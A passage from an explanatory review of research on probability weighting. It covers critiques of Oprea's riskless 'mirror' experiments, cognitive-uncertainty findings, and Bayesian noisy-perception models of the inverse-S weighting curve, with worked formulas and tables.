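Bernheim and colleagues also tested Oprea's replies to the earlier critics. Oprea had argued that errors on the training questions mostly identify people who make little effort in any task. Bernheim and colleagues reason that, if so, people who made no errors should show weaker patterns in lotteries too. In the experiment that used Oprea's format, people without errors were slightly more cautious with lotteries, choosing the sure sum 81% of the time, compared with 75% for people with errors. In the riskless tasks, the figures were 49% for people without errors and 58% for people with errors.

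The lottery result is weaker evidence than it seems. Guessing makes people look less cautious in single choices, but it strengthens the fourfold pattern on price lists, the method Oprea used. The riskless tasks are more informative. In those tasks, guessing should have brought people who made errors close to a 50% split between the options, but they still leaned toward the sure sum.

Oprea also replied that feedback had corrected people's misunderstandings. In Bernheim and colleagues' main experiment, people received feedback on practice tables, yet those who had made errors in practice were much more likely to mistake riskless tasks for lotteries later. Training evidently does not remove all confusion. However, these tables differed from Oprea's questions, so the result does not show how much confusion remained in Oprea's experiment.

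People also described their thinking differently. In the experiment with Oprea's format, 70% of those who began with the riskless tasks said they had made calculations in them, compared with 50% of those who began with lotteries. This is hard to reconcile with the 75% of Oprea's participants who reported using the same or similar strategies for both. Those who said that the riskless tasks did not require calculation chose the sure sum 64% of the time, compared with 54% for those who calculated. People who saw no need to calculate probably did not understand that the amount they could have calculated was also certain.

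These experiments meet a standard that Oprea proposed in the 2025 reply, which said that researchers should test whether people's mistakes with mirrors go in the direction prospect theory predicts, rather than how often people make them. In the new experiment, people without training errors made mistakes in 8% of riskless choices, but the mistakes did not go in that direction, as these people showed neither extra caution nor a common ratio effect.

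But Oprea's main evidence comes from valuations, and Bernheim and colleagues studied only choices. Random mistakes produce the fourfold pattern only in valuations, so both sets of results could be correct. Much of the fourfold pattern in valuations may come from error, while caution in choices between lotteries may reflect what people want. Vieider's results do not fit this division, because they come from choices.

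### Does doubt reveal a mistake?

Oprea also found that people who doubted their own valuations showed a stronger fourfold pattern. Other economists have used such doubt as a sign that a decision was difficult or prone to error. Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they were less than fully confident in their choices. For half of the choices between lotteries, the most important reason was that they could not know what they would receive. Doubt of this kind need not mean that they thought they had chosen badly.

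Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*, repeated these questions with 206 people and added another for those who gave this reason. In 74% of the cases where this reason was the most important one, people said the uncertain outcome made it hard to know which option was best for them. So the doubt was mostly about the decision, which is what Enke and Graeber had intended the question to measure.

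Enke and Graeber agree, however, that doubt is not a general test for mistakes. They suggest that some departures from standard theory may be the choices of people with imperfect information about what is best for them, rather than mistakes or unusual tastes. On this view, someone who pays $4 for a 10% chance of $25 may be making a reasonable guess about what the chance is worth to them.

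## Could the curve come from imprecise perception of numbers?

If someone who pays $4 for a 10% chance of $25 is making a reasonable guess, a theory should explain why such guesses err in a predictable direction. According to one family of theories, based on cognitive noise, people perceive numbers with random error, as they do weight or brightness, and allow for the error by relying partly on what they expect.

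Khaw, Li and Woodford (2017) developed this idea for sums of money in *Risk Aversion as a Perceptual Bias*. People who compare two similar weights do not always give the same answer, and choices between gambles vary in the same way. In a 1951 experiment, a subject could pay five cents for an even chance of winning a larger sum. The subject accepted gradually more often as the sum rose, but accepted half the time only when the sum was above ten cents, which would have made the bet fair. Economists would usually attribute this to a dislike of risk. Khaw and colleagues show that someone who allows for their own imprecise perception of the sums may demand better than fair terms even if they value every cent equally. Khaw and colleagues later extended the model to probabilities, and attributed every departure from expected value in people's bids to noise and people's best response to it.

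### A noisy reading and an expectation

Suppose the mind represents a probability p by its log odds, with a random error that averages zero and has a variance of ν²:

reading = ln(p / (1 − p)) + error

The person also has a prior, an expectation about which odds are likely to come up. Suppose the prior is a bell curve over log odds, with mean m and variance s². Bayes' rule then gives the best estimate:

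estimate = λ × reading + (1 − λ) × m, where λ = s² / (s² + ν²)

The weight on the reading, λ, is close to 1 when the noise is small and close to 0 when the noise is large. The correction makes sense because a very low reading is more likely than an ordinary one to contain a downward error.

Over many readings the errors cancel out. If w is the probability that corresponds to the average estimate, then

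ln(w / (1 − w)) = λ × ln(p / (1 − p)) + (1 − λ) × m

This is the log-odds weighting formula. Its sensitivity is λ, and the logarithm of its elevation is (1 − λ) × m.

For example, suppose the prior is centered on 50%, so that m is zero, and λ is 0.6. A 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. Since 9^0.6 is about 3.7, the person treats the odds as 1 to 3.7, which is a chance of about 21%. By the same calculation, 90% becomes 79%. This person would pay about $21 for a 10% chance of $100, even with no taste for risk.

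| Weight on the reading | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 0.6 | 6% | 21% | 50% | 79% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 34% | 50% | 66% | 80% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

More noise flattens the curve. In the last row, the reading carries no information about the probability, so the person treats all probabilities the same, which is probability neglect in the strict sense. In this model, people who neglect the odds and people who respond to them unevenly differ only in how noisy their readings are.

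The model also predicts how much a person's answers to the same question will vary. The variance of the estimate is λ(1 − λ)s², which is largest when λ is one half. People who hardly respond to the odds should therefore give steady answers near their prior, whereas people who guess at random give erratic ones.

### Doubt and difficulty

Researchers cannot observe the noise directly, but people may be aware of some of it. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) asked 500 people online what sure sum they valued as much as a lottery with a given chance of paying between $15 and $25. After each answer, people said how certain they were that the lottery's true value to them lay within 50 cents of it. Enke and Graeber define cognitive uncertainty as 100% minus this stated certainty. People expressed some doubt about 83% of their answers, and they reported similar doubt when the same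 lottery came up again (a correlation of 0.70).

The more doubt people expressed, the less they responded to the odds. An extra percentage point of probability raised their valuation by 0.73% of the prize on average when they had no doubt, but by only about 0.40% at 50% doubt. The median answer given without doubt showed essentially no probability weighting. Doubt was greatest for middling probabilities, which would make the curve flattest there.

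This correlation has a simpler explanation. Someone who multiplies the prize by its probability will be sure of the answer and will show no weighting, whether or not other people misperceive the odds. So Enke and Graeber also made the odds harder to process. When people saw a 10% chance written as "(7×6/2 − 11)%", their doubt rose by 45% and their valuations became much less sensitive to the odds. In an earlier experiment with 700 people, a computer drew the chance of winning from a range of five percentage points on either side of the usual figure. This leaves the overall chance the same, but doubt rose by 23% and the curve again became flatter. If the weighting curve were fixed, rewriting a probability would not change its weight.

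The same thing happens when people only judge how likely something is. Another 500 people saw balls drawn from one of two bags and estimated the chance that they came from a particular bag. Going from no doubt to 50% doubt made their estimates 21 percentage points less responsive to the correct probability. People who doubted their stock market forecasts also gave answers closer to 50%. A taste for risk cannot explain these results, because people only reported their beliefs.

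However, the experiments do not show where the difficulty arises. Enke and Graeber say their measure cannot distinguish imprecise perception from uncertain preferences or trouble with arithmetic, and they model the noise as part of the final answer, not the reading of the probability. But Shubatt and Yang reversed the curve by asking for a probability instead of a sum of money. If people simply mistook 10% for 21%, they would do so whichever question they were answering, so at least some of the noise must enter when people turn odds and prizes into an answer.

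### Adapting to the odds

In the basic model, the noise is the same whatever odds a person is used to. But according to efficient coding, a theory from neuroscience, the brain has limited capacity, so it should represent values more precisely when it expects to encounter them often. Someone who mostly sees chances near 50% should then find it easier to tell 49% from 51% than someone who mostly sees long shots.

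Frydman and Jin (2023), in *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*, applied this theory to lotteries. In their model, a fixed number of simple units, which they call neurons, each switch on or off in response to a probability. The chance that a unit switches on is

θ(p) = sin²(π × F(p) / 2)

where F(p) is the person's prior chance that a lottery's probability will be p or lower. Where the person expects many probabilities to fall, F rises quickly, so a small change in p makes a noticeable difference to how many units switch on. The estimates, and therefore the valuations, should respond most strongly in that range.

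To test this, Frydman and Jin recruited 750 people and analyzed the answers of 532, after excluding those who valued worse odds more highly or failed an attention check. Everyone used a slider to value chances of winning $25. The first 30 lotteries accustomed people to a particular range of odds, and six test lotteries followed. The table, calculated from the published regressions, shows how much an extra percentage point in the chance of winning added to valuations in the test. It would add 25 cents if people valued the lotteries at their expected value.

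| Odds in the test | People used to similar odds | People used to other odds |
|---|---|---|
| 11% to 31% | 15 cents | 5 cents |
| 38% to 62% | 30 cents | 18 cents |
| 69% to 89% | 25 cents | 22 cents |

The difference at high odds was not statistically significant, but it was significant in a similar experiment with 600 other people. So thirty lotteries were enough to change the slope of the curve, at least for low and moderate odds. This is hard to reconcile with a stable taste for risk.

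This result also contradicts the basic model. People who have seen mostly middling odds should have a narrower prior, which means a smaller s² and a smaller λ. Their curve should therefore become flatter in the middle, but it became steeper. Frydman and Jin conclude that experience must change how precisely people read the odds, as well as what they expect. They acknowledge that the result also fits the theory that people compare a probability with others they remember.

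The experiment explains changes in the curve better than it explains the curve's usual shape. If value is proportional to money, the fitted valuations imply a weight slightly below 11% for an 11% chance, which is not overweighting. Frydman and Jin find overweighting of small probabilities only when they assume a fairly strong bend in the value function.

### Counting dots and pricing gambles

If the curve comes from perception, it should also appear when people judge proportions outside of gambles. In 2020 Hang Zhang, Xiangjuan Ren and Laurence Maloney compared two kinds of task. In one, people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were black or white. In the other, 75 people made repeated choices between gambles and sure sums, which narrowed down each gamble's certainty equivalent. People tend to overestimate small proportions of dots, for example answering 15% when 10% are black,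 and to underestimate large ones. Attitudes to risk can't explain these errors, because estimating dots involves no gamble.

Zhang and colleagues fitted both tasks with a bounded log-odds model. As *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty Underlies the Distortion* explains, the model assumes that the mind represents any probability or frequency by its log odds, on a noisy scale of limited length. Probabilities beyond either end of the scale get the same reading as the end itself. The model then moves each reading toward a single anchor, and the weight on the reading is

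1 / (1 + κ × V(p))

where V(p) is proportional to p(1 − p) and κ is a constant for each person. The anchor therefore has the most influence at 50%, where a proportion estimated from a sample is least certain.

The limited scale could help explain Perfors and Van Dam's finding that people noticed a tiny risk of losing everything but mostly ignored its size. If 1 in 10,000 and 15 in 10,000 are both below the scale's lower end, people would perceive them as the same. To explain why people noticed the risk at all, the model would also have to assume that they recognize zero risk as a special case. It also doesn't explain why people would bid nothing for insurance against a 1% risk.

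Similar curves in the two tasks do not prove that they have the same cause. People have to estimate a proportion of dots at a glance, but they can read "10%" without error. For the perceptual theory to apply to printed odds, people's sense of how large 10% is must be imprecise.

### What the Bayesian reanalysis adds

In *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation*, Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025) put these theories into one framework and tested them against the same data. In their framework, as in the basic model, a person combines a noisy reading with a prior. But the reading can be more precise for some probabilities than for others, and the prior can have any shape.

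They show that three effects can distort the estimate. Near 0% or 100%, estimates move inward because a probability cannot lie outside that range. The prior draws estimates toward the values a person expects. Estimates also move away from regions where readings are precise. If readings are precise near zero and less precise toward the middle, a reading of 10% could come from a fairly wide range of probabilities above 10% but only a narrow range below it, so the best estimate is above 10%.

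With log odds and a small noise variance σ², this last effect shifts the estimate by approximately

2σ² × p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

The shift is upward below 50%, downward above it, and zero at 0%, 50% and 100%, which gives an inverse-S curve. Precision that is highest near both ends of the scale is enough to produce this curve, even if people don't expect middling odds.

Tong and colleagues then used behavior to estimate how precise the readings were, without assuming a formula for precision. They used the dot judgments of 86 people, the 75 people's certainty equivalents, and 187,150 choices between gambles by 153 people. In all three datasets, precision was highest near 0 and 100%.

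The flexible model also fitted better than the fixed weighting formulas, the bounded log-odds model, and a version of efficient coding in which precision exactly matches the prior. It also fitted better than a model in which people read all probabilities with equal precision and only the ends of the scale distort their estimates. That model predicts the largest distortion near 0 and 100%, where the inverse-S curve has almost none.

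The flexible model can have about 400 adjustable values per person, which gives it an advantage in fitting the data. Tong and colleagues penalized it for each one, and it still scored best. It also predicted data that they had kept out of the fitting. But for the dots, a version with the bounded log-odds scale and a flexible prior did about as well. The evidence is therefore stronger for high precision near the ends than for any exact curve.

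In a new experiment that tested the rival views of the prior, 26 people judged proportions of dots. The true proportions clustered around two values, one on each side of 50%, and people's estimates moved toward both values. A model with one anchor cannot produce this pattern, and efficient coding with a matched prior predicts that estimates will move away from the two values. The fitted prior had two peaks, but the precision of readings was still highest near 0 and 100%.

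This conflicts with Frydman and Jin's conclusion that precision adapts within a session. The results may differ because one experiment used dots and the other used printed odds and prices. Tong and colleagues suggest that expectations change quickly and precision changes slowly, but that does not explain why 30 lotteries made valuations more sensitive to familiar odds. No one has yet repeated the two-peak experiment with stated probabilities and money.

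### How much noise depends on the problem

Even if people read every probability with the same precision, some choices would be noisier than others. In *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, Enke and Shubatt (2023) measured how error rates varied across 2,220 pairs of lotteries. They paid people a bonus for picking the lottery with the higher expected value, so they could identify every error. They then built an index that predicts the error rate from a pair's features.

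The best predictor was a measure called excess dissimilarity, which is the average gap between two lotteries' matched outcomes (the distance Shubatt and Yang also use) minus the difference in expected value. It is $4 for a choice between $5 for sure and a 10% chance of $25, and $10 for a choice between $15 for sure and a 50% chance of $25.

Enke and Shubatt applied the index to a million ordinary choices in 11,000 problems. From the least to the most complex problems, the share of people who chose the lottery with the lower expected value rose by 35 to 39 percentage points, and so did the share who changed their minds when they saw the problem again. Across problems, the correlation between complexity and changes of mind was 0.56.

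They also let the amount of noise in a standard choice model depend on complexity. This extra parameter improved the model's fit by 14%, more than a bent value function, loss aversion and probability weighting did together. Researchers who assume equal noise in all problems may therefore mistake differences in difficulty for differences in taste. For example, if people choose between a lottery and a sure sum of lower value, making the comparison harder lowers the share who choose the lottery toward 50%, which looks like caution.

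The size of this effect supports theories based on noise but not the specific claim that people misperceive probabilities, because the index mostly reflects how hard it is to compare two whole lotteries. Enke and Shubatt also assume that distorted probabilities are errors and not preferences, so their results cannot establish that they are errors.

### A cautious observer

Peters, Adamou and colleagues (2020), in *What are we weighting for?*, explain the curve without assuming any misperception. They suppose that people have to estimate the odds from a limited number of observations and sensibly allow for error in their estimates.

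Estimates of small probabilities tend to have larger errors relative to the true value. If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance, almost every series of 100 observations will contain it once or not at all. An observer will then estimate its probability as either zero or 1%, which is ten times too high. An event with a 50% chance will almost always occur between 35 and 65 times in 100 observations, so the estimate will be off by less than a third of the true value.

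Peters and colleagues assume that people dislike surprises, so their model adds the standard error to each estimated probability and then scales the results to total 100%. If someone has seen an event in 10 of 100 trials, the standard error is 3 percentage points, both for the event and for its absence. The adjusted chances are 13% and 93%, which scale to about 12% and 88%. If the person has seen it in 1 of 10 trials, the standard error is about 9.5 points and the scaled chances are about 16% and 84%. The correction disappears with unlimited data.

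The resulting curve has an inverse-S shape. Peters and colleagues described the decision maker's beliefs with a wider bell curve than the experimenter's and also shifted its center. Their fit to the 1992 data was practically indistinguishable from that of Tversky and Kahneman's formula. The wider spread produces the bend in the curve, but the shift in the center is a separate assumption that estimation error alone does not explain.

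Peters and colleagues take no side on whether the person or the experimenter has the right odds. Outside the laboratory, a person who seems to overweight a risk may know more than the critic, or may rightly distrust the figures. In February 2020, for example, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributed Americans' worry about the coronavirus to a failure to consider its low probability, and a major outbreak followed within a month. In an experiment, the researcher sets the odds, but Peters and colleagues say participants may still doubt the researcher's sincerity or their own grasp of the rules.

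Cubitt and colleagues' experiment counts against this as a full explanation. People who knew they had seen the whole deck of cards had no sampling error to allow for, yet their curve had an inverse-S shape. The assumption of caution is also odd for gains. A cautious person might plan for an unlikely loss as if it were more likely, but has no similar reason to overpay for an unlikely prize.

### Is the prior measured or chosen to fit?

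A theory that allows any prior can explain almost any curve, and in most of this work researchers infer the prior from the same answers it is supposed to explain. Enke and Graeber estimate the default answer at 0.40 and 0.43 of the prize for lotteries and 0.52 for judgments of probability, but say they have no general theory of where it comes from. One proposal is that people start by treating all possible outcomes as equally likely, so the default should fall as the number of outcomes rises. Enke and Graeber found mixed results when they raised the number from two to ten.

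People often use "50:50" to mean that they do not know, which makes a default near 50% plausible but does not measure what the default is. Enke and Graeber give the example of Barack Obama in 2011, when intelligence officers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan at anywhere from 30% to 95%. Obama called it a flip of the coin.

Frydman and Jin measured people's expectations by asking how likely the next lottery's odds were to fall into each of ten ranges. Before the first lottery, people on average expected middle odds more than extreme ones, and about 23% considered all ranges equally likely. After 15 lotteries, their expectations resembled the odds they had seen. People who expected odds in a particular range also responded more, 15 lotteries later, to differences between odds in that range, though the evidence was clear only for low odds.

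The initial expectations fit poorly with efficient coding. In an April 2023 version of the paper, Frydman and Jin derived the usual inverse-S curve from a prior that favors extreme probabilities. The measured prior favored middling ones, which under efficient coding should make the curve steep in the middle. The basic model can produce the usual curve from the measured prior, but it wrongly predicts how the curve changes with experience. Neither model yet explains both the usual curve and how it changes using measured expectations. The measurements may be unreliable, though, because stating a probability for each range of probabilities is a strange task, and people had no financial reason to do it carefully.

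### Can noise explain elevation?

In the basic model, every curve crosses the diagonal at the center of the prior, because there the reading and the expectation agree. If people share a prior and differ only in noise, their curves will be more or less steep but will all cross at the same point. Noise alone therefore cannot explain why one person gives every chance of winning a higher weight than another does. For that, the two people need different priors, and a fitted curve shows what the prior would have to be:

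log odds of the prior = ln(elevation) / (1 − sensitivity)

Gonzalez and Wu's median estimates imply a prior centered on about 39%, and Imai and colleagues' averages imply one centered on about 48%. Both are plausible. Stott's medians, which combine almost no bend with a high elevation, imply a prior centered on 99.98%. That is too high to be plausible, but Stott's value function was so sharply bent that it may have distorted the elevation.

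The choices about side effects are a better test, because the same people also made matching choices about money. Suter and colleagues' average curves imply a prior of about 74% for losing money and 93% for side effects. People have little obvious reason to expect such different odds in matching problems. A dread of side effects, or a habit of looking only at the worst outcome, is a more natural explanation. In Richard's data from Moldova, people differed mostly in elevation, the feature that noise explains least well.

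### An explanation of prospect theory or a rival?

Imprecise perception of numbers could explain why choices fit prospect theory's curve. Tong and colleagues take this approach by replacing the fixed weighting formula in cumulative prospect theory with their estimated probabilities. This is close to what Kahneman and Tversky had in mind, if Wakker is right that they always based the theory on perception. Frydman and Jin note that the same account could explain how people value Oprea's deterministic mirrors, because the proportion of full boxes is also a number that people may perceive imprecisely. If so, valuations of mirrors should change with the proportions people expect, but no one has tested this.

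If the curve comes from noisy perception rather than people's preferences, it should become straighter when the odds are easier to process and change when people get used to different odds. Enke and Graeber's experiments support the first prediction, and Frydman and Jin's support the second.

The basic perceptual account also doesn't explain why an outcome's weight would depend on its rank, as it does in cumulative prospect theory. If people misperceive each probability separately, each outcome gets its own distorted weight, as in the 1979 version of the theory. Leaving out rank may be an advantage, given how little effect it had in Bernheim and Sprenger's experiments, but the account then needs another way to avoid predicting that people will prefer plainly worse lotteries with many outcomes.

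Evidence that people perceive probabilities imprecisely doesn't rule out a taste for risk. Frydman and Jin say that people might still apply a weighting curve to odds they perceive correctly. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to measure how precisely each person reads probabilities in a task without risk, use that to predict the person's curve for lotteries, and see how much of the actual curve the prediction leaves unexplained.
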